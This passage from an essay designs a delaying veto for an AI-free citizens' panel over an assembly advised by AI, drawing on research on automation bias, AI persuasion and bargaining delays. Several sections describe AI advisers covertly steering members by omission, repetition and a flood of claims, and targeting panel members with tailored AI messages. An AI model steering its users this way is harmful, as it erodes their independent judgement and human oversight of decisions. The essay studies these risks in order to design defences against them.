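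Outside the laboratory, short waits do seem to prevent some impulsive acts. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) compared American states before and after they changed their laws, and estimated that making buyers wait a few days for a handgun reduced gun homicides by about 17 per cent.

A person who wants a gun in a rage may not want it a few days later, but the probe assembly voted after months of study. Its members have also voted in public, whereas Grimm and Mengel's players had not yet committed to anything. The cooling-off research may be more relevant to how members respond to the panel's objection. Members annoyed that 50 amateurs have delayed their decision might read the objection more fairly a month later than on the day it arrives.

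Accepting a low offer isn't clearly the better choice, either. Someone who rejects an insulting share gives up money to punish unfairness, and may still think that was right the next day. The experiments show that waiting can change a person's answer, but they don't show whether the change is an improvement.

### Time to think about AI advice

If AI advisers steered the assembly into supporting the launch, members would have to notice that advice they had already accepted was wrong, which is harder than calming down.

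The early research was fairly encouraging. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, gave 199 people AI suggestions about how to cut the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to decide for themselves before seeing the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These people followed wrong suggestions less often than people who received the suggestion and an explanation straight away. But they still followed some wrong suggestions, and people tended to dislike the designs that worked best. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, varied how long people had to consider an AI system's predictions about students' results. People with more time were better at rejecting wrong predictions. But the times ranged only from about 10 to 25 seconds, so the experiment mostly shows that people need enough time to look at the evidence.

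Recent studies with language models are less encouraging. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), Bo, Wan and Anderson had 400 people answer law-school reasoning questions or estimate quantities from pictures. Each person answered alone, saw a language model's advice, and then answered again. The researchers tried three ways of making people more careful. One was to show the model's reasoning without its final answer, so that people had to work out the conclusion themselves. People followed bad advice less often, but they also rejected more good advice, so they generally became no better at telling the two apart.

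This kind of reconsideration could make the panel's veto harmful. In the earlier illustration, the panel objected to 35 unsound proposals and 285 sound ones. If its objections made the assembly more cautious in general, and the assembly dropped a fifth of each group, it would avoid seven mistakes but lose 57 good decisions. When both kinds of error are equally bad, the veto does more good than harm only if members are more than eight times as likely to drop an unsound proposal as a sound one (285 divided by 35). The requirement is much weaker for irreversible decisions. If an unsound launch does ten times as much harm as a sound one does good, even indiscriminate caution does slightly more good than harm, before counting the harm from delay.

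Another common suggestion is that people form their own opinion before seeing the AI system's. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett et al., 2025) tested this in a randomised trial with 70 clinicians. On average, those who saw the system's diagnosis first scored 85 per cent, those who made their own diagnosis first scored 82 per cent, and those with only conventional resources scored 75 per cent. The order made little difference. However, the system's advice was usually good, so the trial is better evidence of what people lose by working without AI than of how they might resist its mistakes.

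*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested how wrong advice from a language model affects doctors' diagnoses. The study gave 44 doctors six cases, with advice they could use or ignore. For half of the doctors, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73 per cent, against 85 per cent for the others. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically.

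*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people answered reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. People could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the assistant was right, and about 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even when it had misled them. The second experiment added time pressure, and the third added payment and feedback for each answer. These changes affected overall accuracy, but a faulty assistant still lowered it in every condition.

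These studies all lasted minutes or hours, and most used puzzles or cases with known answers. A year might allow slower kinds of correction, such as a critic publishing a rebuttal that members eventually read. Still, the studies make it doubtful that more time and a good reason to look would be enough for members to find the advisers' mistakes.

### What should change before the second vote

The evidence is weakest for the idea that time alone changes decisions. Waiting helps with impulsive decisions and makes a second estimate a little more independent of the first, but neither effect is likely to matter much to the probe assembly. In Sweden, a twelve-month delay had almost no effect until the vote was close.

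The evidence for bringing in new people is much stronger. A second person's estimate was worth three to ten times as much as a second estimate from the same person. An election during the delay, as in Norway before 1821 or Finland before 1987, brings in new members, but also new party loyalties. The panel also brings in new people, but members could easily give its view too little weight. Yaniv and Kleinberger found in *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000) that people tend to give their own first opinion too much weight when they receive someone else's. Members who had voted for the launch would probably discount the panel's objection for this reason as well as for its technical mistakes.

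The effect of new information is harder to assess, because in both parliamentary cases the information arrived together with political pressure. New information probably matters most when members can use it to change the proposal. The Swedish law survived after the government, needing votes, added privacy protections. Edwards could not answer the criticisms of her bill without risking the override, and the bill failed. An assembly that could only accept or reject the original charter would have to either ignore a good objection or give up the launch.

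There is hardly any direct evidence on changing the advisers. Shaw and Nave's results suggest that it could matter, because people's accuracy followed the assistant's much more closely than one would hope. Different advisers might correct the original ones' mistakes, unless they shared the same flaws. A simpler precaution would be to have members read the objection and write a response before any adviser comments. This would not protect them from advice they had already absorbed, but they would at least briefly consider the panel's reasons before an adviser supplied an answer.

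## A delaying veto for a body that deliberates without AI

If members must answer the panel's objection before their advisers comment on it, the rules also need to cover what happens before and after that answer. Earlier cases suggest most of the other steps, and the probes can show how those steps would work together.

### One objection from start to finish

The panel and the assembly receive the charter on the same day. The panel votes first and seals the result in an envelope, so that neither body can follow the other. After the assembly votes 180 to 120 to launch, its chair opens the envelope and finds that the panel voted 35 to 15 to object, which starts the year's delay.

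The panel has a month to publish its reasons, in no more than 20 pages. It must separate claims of fact from judgements of value, and say what change would satisfy it. Here its factual claim is that the charter sets no upper limit on suffering, and its value judgement is that no amount of happiness could make up for extreme suffering. If the panel mixed the two together, members who saw the factual claim refuted might assume that the value judgement had been refuted too.

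The assembly then has a month to reply at no greater length. Members must support each factual claim with something the panel can check without AI, such as the text of the charter, a calculation a person can follow or a witness the panel can question. If the reply cites an annex that limits suffering in each settlement, the panel can read the annex. But if it cites a forecast that almost no settlement would ever reach the limit, from a simulation too large for anyone to follow, members must label that claim as unchecked. The claim could still be true, so the rule will sometimes weaken the assembly's best evidence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how people could lose influence without any sudden AI takeover, warns that human review of AI decisions may itself come to depend on more AI. The labels would at least show members where this had happened.

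The panel takes a month to check the reply. If it still objects, 60 new people spend three months on the points in dispute. Half work without AI, and half use AI advisers from a different developer. If both groups conclude that the panel misread the charter, it probably did. If only the assisted group thinks so, its advisers may have informed or misled it. The unassisted group should then read the arguments that convinced the others, at ordinary length, and judge whether they are sound. A sound argument should usually pass, though a persuasive bad one might too.

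The assembly debates the findings for a month and votes again by name, without party instructions. Members choose between the original charter and a stricter one, then vote between the winner and no launch. An ordinary majority is enough. For irreversible steps, the rules could require a longer delay or a two-thirds majority.

| Step | Closest precedent | Untested part |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | American and Spanish vetoes | Citizens writing them without AI about a highly technical proposal |
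| Reply | East Belgium's duty to answer its citizens' assemblies | A reply that people can check without AI |
| Fresh examination | The hybrid confirmation tree, on existing data from small tasks | Different people and different advisers on a question of value |
| Second vote | Britain, Ireland and many presidential systems | An assembly that relies on AI both times |
| Extra protection for irreversible steps | The Lords' absolute veto over extending a Parliament | A rule for deciding which steps are irreversible |

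The precedents support the ordinary procedures for delay but are much less useful for the parts designed for AI. There appears to be no record of any country trying the steps together.

### If the advisers have steered the assembly

Giving the assembly the last word may defeat the purpose of this procedure. Suppose the advisers have favoured the launch from the start by leaving out some considerations and repeating others too often. During the delay, they explain the objection to any member who asks, suggest points for the reply and answer each new doubt within minutes. By the second vote, members have had another seven to twelve months of the same influence without feeling steered, since any who felt steered would already have changed advisers.

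They also have a legitimate reason to dismiss the panel's objections. Most objections in the illustration with 1,000 proposals were wrong, so an assembly that tracked the outcomes would learn to override them. That habit would serve the assembly well until its advisers misled it. The veto might then help in ordinary disputes, where members could have found the mistake themselves, but fail in the case the panel was created to handle.

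Research on AI in group discussion gives this worry some support. In 2024 Tessler, Bakker and colleagues introduced the Habermas Machine, a system of language models that looks for common ground. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), each participant writes an opinion, the system drafts several group statements, and participants vote for one and criticise it. The system then revises the statement and they vote again. *Habermolt* (2026), a paper on delegating deliberation to AI representatives, reports that people in a large British study rated the system's statements above those of human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56 per cent preferred the AI statements. It also cites Volpe's objection that building a system to maximise agreement may conflict with people's freedom to work out their views together.

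A group can like an AI mediator that is also changing its decisions. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked groups of three to discuss for five minutes how to divide money among three charities. Across the experiments, $7,200 of real donations was at stake. In the larger experiment, with 675 people, each group had two rounds with an AI facilitator and one without. The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, which was already high, but most people preferred having one. They often said that it made the discussion more inclusive, although it did not make members' shares of the talking more equal.

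The average share for one charity, the Global Fund for Women, was 5.5 percentage points lower with one style of facilitator and 3.8 points lower with the other. Judging from the transcripts, the facilitators appear to have given unusual proposals extra weight just by repeating them in summaries. Parisi and colleagues call this analysis exploratory and did not design the experiments to detect such shifts. If the finding holds up, advisers could steer an assembly without anyone intending it, and neither the members' trust in the process nor their level of agreement would reveal this influence.

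Advisers that set out to persuade can have a much larger effect. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. The discussions usually lasted about 14 minutes. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved people on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something else.

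| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Members of the public who did best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | About 10 |
| AI without limits | About 13 |

The panel consists of ordinary members of the public, so it would start at a large disadvantage. AI's persuasive advantage seemed to come from the amount of information it could deliver, about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when the researchers slowed it down. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were poor at noticing which persuaders said false things.

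The probe assembly's members know the subject and talk for months with advisers whose job is to inform them, whereas the experiments used strangers who had volunteered for paid surveys. These differences matter, but the experiments still make it hard to assume that a good objection would win simply because members had time to read it.

### Winning back thirty votes

Suppose 135 members would have supported the launch without AI advice, and steering added the other 45. To defeat the launch, the panel then needs 30 of those 45 to return to the view they would otherwise have held.

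Some of the steering might fade with time. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the steering in the assembly faded in the same proportion, only about seven of the 45 extra votes would remain, and the launch would fail by 142 votes to 158. This is the most encouraging evidence for a long delay, but it comes from people who had one short conversation and had not voted in public. Members who kept consulting the advisers would renew the effect. The human persuaders' effect also faded, from 7.3 points to 0.4, so members might forget the panel's objection just as completely.

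The rules could therefore forbid members to discuss the launch with AI advisers for the last few months of the delay, and require them to reread the objection just before the vote. The ban would be hard to enforce on private devices, and members would lose help they might need to understand the charter. A ban would make more sense for a launch that nobody can call back than for an ordinary bill.

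New members could help if they did not consult the same advisers. If 45 per cent of them favoured the launch, as the old members would have done without AI, replacing 100 of the 300 would still leave 165 votes for it. Even a tie would require replacing 200 members, and few elections change that many seats. If the rules instead gave the second vote to 300 new people without AI, an unassisted body would be making the decision, and the panel's power to delay would become close to a binding veto.

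Different advisers are easier to arrange than a new assembly, but like the nine AI judges, they may make many of the same mistakes. Their developers may also share interests. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that whoever supplies persuasive AI could tilt a contest by choosing which positions it will argue for, even if both sides have equal access to it.

A second adviser might be better used to argue for the panel's objection inside the assembly. The panel would remain free of AI, while members would hear its case from an advocate as quick and well informed as the one against it. This would do little about considerations that both systems missed, and two fast advocates might make more claims than members could absorb. Limiting both to a few pages would help, since AI lost its advantage over coached debaters when the researchers held it to human speed and length.

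Publishing the objection brings in critics whom neither body has chosen. If an outsider finds a false claim or an omitted clause, members have something definite to correct. Outsiders have less to point to if the advisers said nothing false and only encouraged members to give too much weight to one value. Outsiders may also have taken their own views from the same systems. Kulveit and colleagues add that people may find government decisions harder to understand or criticise as AI takes over more of the work.

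A two-thirds threshold would stop this launch even if nobody changed sides. But a system that won over 45 members might also win over the 20 more it would need to meet the threshold. The threshold also lets 101 members and the panel block a launch that the other 199 support for good reasons. It is most useful when the steering is moderate and the step is irreversible.

None of these measures helps if the advisers steer the assembly away from acting, because the panel can object only to the assembly's decisions to act.

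### When the panel's refusal should stand

An absolute veto is better than a delaying one when the assembly probably can't correct itself, the step is irreversible, and it can still be taken later. The launch may meet all three conditions. If members cannot explain the case for the charter without their advisers, and the same developer trained every adviser, a second vote by the same members is weak protection. If the first refusal was a mistake, the probes can still leave in ten years.

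The usual complaint is that 35 people would then decide for everyone. One response is to let the assembly bring the launch back later to a new panel, whose refusal would again be final for the time being. But asking new panels until one agrees weakens the protection. If each panel is right 70 per cent of the time and makes its mistakes independently, the chance that three panels would all block a sound launch is less than 3 per cent, but the chance that at least one would approve an unsound launch is about 66 per cent.

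Three separate panels sitting at once and deciding by majority would be better than one. They would block about 78 per cent of unsound launches, up from 70 per cent for a single panel, and about 22 per cent of sound ones, down from 30 per cent. The gain would be smaller if the panels tended to make the same mistakes. If all three rejected the charter because most of the public does not accept that happiness can make up for agony, their refusal would look more like a good reason to rewrite the charter than an error.

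A binding veto also increases the incentive to capture the panel, and someone must decide which proposals the veto covers. If the assembly decided, a steered majority could classify the launch as reversible and so avoid the veto. As with deadlines, the decision should go to someone outside the assembly who can judge without its advisers.

### Who pays for the delay

A year's delay can seem trivial or terrible, depending on whose lives are counted. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has set out the calculation both ways, 23 years apart.

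*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins by estimating how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10 trillion stars, and each might support 10 billion people. On those figures, every second of delay in settling it loses the potential for more than 10 trillion human lives. This seems to make speed urgent for someone who wants to maximise the total number of worthwhile lives.

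He concludes the opposite. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years loses only a tiny share of what is possible. A disaster that ended humanity or permanently and severely damaged its prospects could lose nearly all of it. Reducing the chance of such a disaster by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By the same arithmetic, a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by one in a billion.

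The argument that seems to favour the panel applies equally to risks that delay creates. If waiting a year made a disaster even slightly more likely, for example because a rival launched worse probes in the meantime, that would also outweigh the value of the time. The calculation also adds up lives in a way that most of the panel reject. People who think happiness cannot make up for agony would not count those possible settlements as a loss.

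In the same paper, Bostrom notes that someone who cares mainly about people who already exist, or will exist anyway, has more reason to want speed. Bostrom (2026) develops this case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which considers when to launch superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Such AI might cure diseases and ageing, but it might also kill everyone. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year.

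In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 more years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If the chance that it kills everyone is *x*, launching at once raises their life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

so even a 97 per cent risk is roughly worth taking if the only alternative is never to launch.

The panel's power would only postpone a launch, so the timing model is more relevant. Suppose the assembly has voted to launch such a system and the risk stands at 11 per cent after the panel's objection. Launching now gives people an expected 1,246 more years. About 2.5 per cent of them would die during a year's wait, so waiting is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk below about 8.8 per cent. That is a reduction of more than two percentage points, about 20 million times the one in a billion that the 2003 argument requires.

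In general, if safety work reduces the risk at a steady rate *r*, the best time to wait is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln [*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the risk today, *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before a successful launch (1 in 40), and *m*₁ is the yearly death rate after one (1 in 1,400). When the formula gives a negative number, it is best to launch at once. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is zero for a starting risk of 11 per cent, about eight months for 20 per cent, and a little over nine years for 50 per cent.

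These figures leave out future people, and critics object to how others may use them. The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a commenter expects people to quote it as vague support for acceleration, although the calculation sets aside most moral and practical problems. A reply, apparently from Bostrom, says that he would not endorse this standpoint all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible view. The paper does not recommend a policy.

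Even so, it shows why a single length of delay can't suit every decision. Delaying the probes is acceptable on either calculation, because few people alive today would gain much from a launch one year earlier. But delaying a medical breakthrough, or an AI system that promised one, would mostly harm people who are old or seriously ill. Bostrom observes that they have reason to prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. A panel that left them out, perhaps because serving on it was tiring, would probably underestimate the harm of a delay.

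### Publishing the objection without a delay

The panel could publish the same 20 pages as advice, and members would receive them on the same day. Members could vote to postpone the launch themselves if they found the reasons troubling, and if they didn't, a compulsory one-year delay might achieve very little, as it did in Sweden. Advice also does almost no harm when the panel is wrong.

The delay should be credited only with what it adds to published advice. In the illustration, a delay is worthwhile if it loses no more than 3.7 per cent of a decision's value. If published advice alone achieved half of the gain from reconsideration, that limit would drop to about 1.8 per cent. A year's delay to a medicine that saves lives every week would lose far more than that.

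Pure advice is weak because the assembly can go ahead before anyone has read it. A duty to debate the objection and vote again after two weeks would fix this with far less delay than a year-long veto. A longer delay is needed only to allow for a fresh examination, a change of members and the fading of earlier advice, and the rules have to ensure that these happen. A year in which members keep the same advisers and then vote again is probably worse than two weeks with a serious debate.

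An assembly could test how much delay helps before relying on it for anything irreversible. When the panel objected to an ordinary, reversible decision, the assembly could choose at random whether the objection delayed the decision or counted only as advice. After a few years, it could compare how often members changed their minds in each group, and how often events showed that they were right to change them. This would not test the panel on moral questions, or on an assembly that AI had thoroughly steered, but it would replace some of the guesses in the calculation with measurements.

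### A year when AI is changing quickly

When the British Parliament set a two-year delay in 1911, members could expect the question to be much the same at the end of it. That is less likely with AI. Advisers whose abilities doubled every six months would be four times as capable at a second vote one year later, and 16 times as capable after two years. Even in experiments that lasted about seven months, Hackenburg and colleagues used both Claude Opus 4.1 and a successor, Claude Opus 4.6.

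The assembly would therefore hold its second vote with different advisers from the first, even if nobody had planned to change them. Better advisers might find the old ones' mistakes, or they might just be better at persuading members that there were none. Members could keep the old versions available and ask both the same questions. If the answers differed, members would know which points to examine. Matching answers would be only weak evidence that the advice was sound, because a new version may inherit the old one's flaws.

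The proposal may also go out of date during the delay. A year of research might produce safer probes or a way to detect suffering in the settlements, so a rule like Britain's, which largely freezes the text, would do more harm here than it does to an ordinary bill. Bostrom thinks any lead the top AI developer has is only a few months, so a year's delay that bound only one developer could also leave the decision to a rival that had no panel.

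*Habermolt* points out that AI mediators can digest thousands of opinions, but this does not make people think faster. Participants still have to read, write and return as the discussion moves on. This suggests basing the length of the delay on the time people need for this work. The steps in the worked example take seven months, so the assembly could vote then and keep the remaining five months of the year in reserve in case a step overran.

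The delay could also depend on what people learn. When Bostrom adds safety tests to his model, the best plan is to launch soon after good results and wait after bad ones, rather than launch on a fixed date. He also expects safety work to progress fastest in the first weeks or months after a system exists, and still quickly for about a year after that. A delay in that period could be worth much more than an equally long delay before or after it.

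For the panel, this would mean ending the delay once someone had answered the questions in its written reasons. Both sides could abuse this rule, the assembly by declaring poor answers sufficient and the panel by continually asking for more. The people conducting the unassisted half of the fresh examination could decide whether the answers are sufficient, and the assembly could vote anyway after a fixed date. That date would matter most for questions of value, such as whether happiness can make up for agony, because no test result can settle them.

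All of this assumes that AI keeps improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out, in its critique of *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar accounts, that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled, a fixed calendar delay would work about as well for the panel as it does for the House of Lords.

### Working on the panel

A panel that bars AI from its meetings can't stop its members from encountering it elsewhere. AI now writes a growing share of social media posts, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports of political campaigns using it to hold text conversations with voters. Someone who wanted the launch could use AI to send each member friendly messages tailored to that member's worries. Labeling AI messages may not protect members, since earlier research has not found that such labels make messages less persuasive. The assembly's advisers could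 also reach the panel indirectly, through witnesses who had prepared with them or relatives who repeated their arguments.

Secluding the panel, as courts sometimes do with juries, would block most of this for a few weeks. But few people could leave their jobs and families for a year, and those who could would not be typical. Members should therefore finish their main work and vote before the delay begins, with their names secret until then. A quiet period before the panel first meets could also let earlier persuasion fade, although the follow-up results suggest this would take months. Witnesses should answer questions in person, so that members hear even arguments prepared with AI at a speed they can follow.

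Once the panel has voted, there is little reason to lobby its members unless they can still change the result. They can if the panel has the power to end the delay early, after the assembly has amended the charter or given a good reply. How vulnerable this makes the panel depends on the voting rule. If the objection lapsed whenever its support fell below the original two-thirds, a persuader would need to win over only two of the 35 objectors. If lifting it took a majority of the panel, the persuader would need to win over 11, and if it took two-thirds, 19.

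The two-thirds rule protects best against persuasion, but it makes it harder for the panel to admit a mistake. If the reply proved that the panel had misread the charter and 18 of the 35 objectors accepted this, the delay would continue even though 33 of the 50 members now wanted to end it. That would set the probes back a few months. A simple majority would be the better rule for a medicine that people were dying without, despite the greater risk that someone had swayed the panel.
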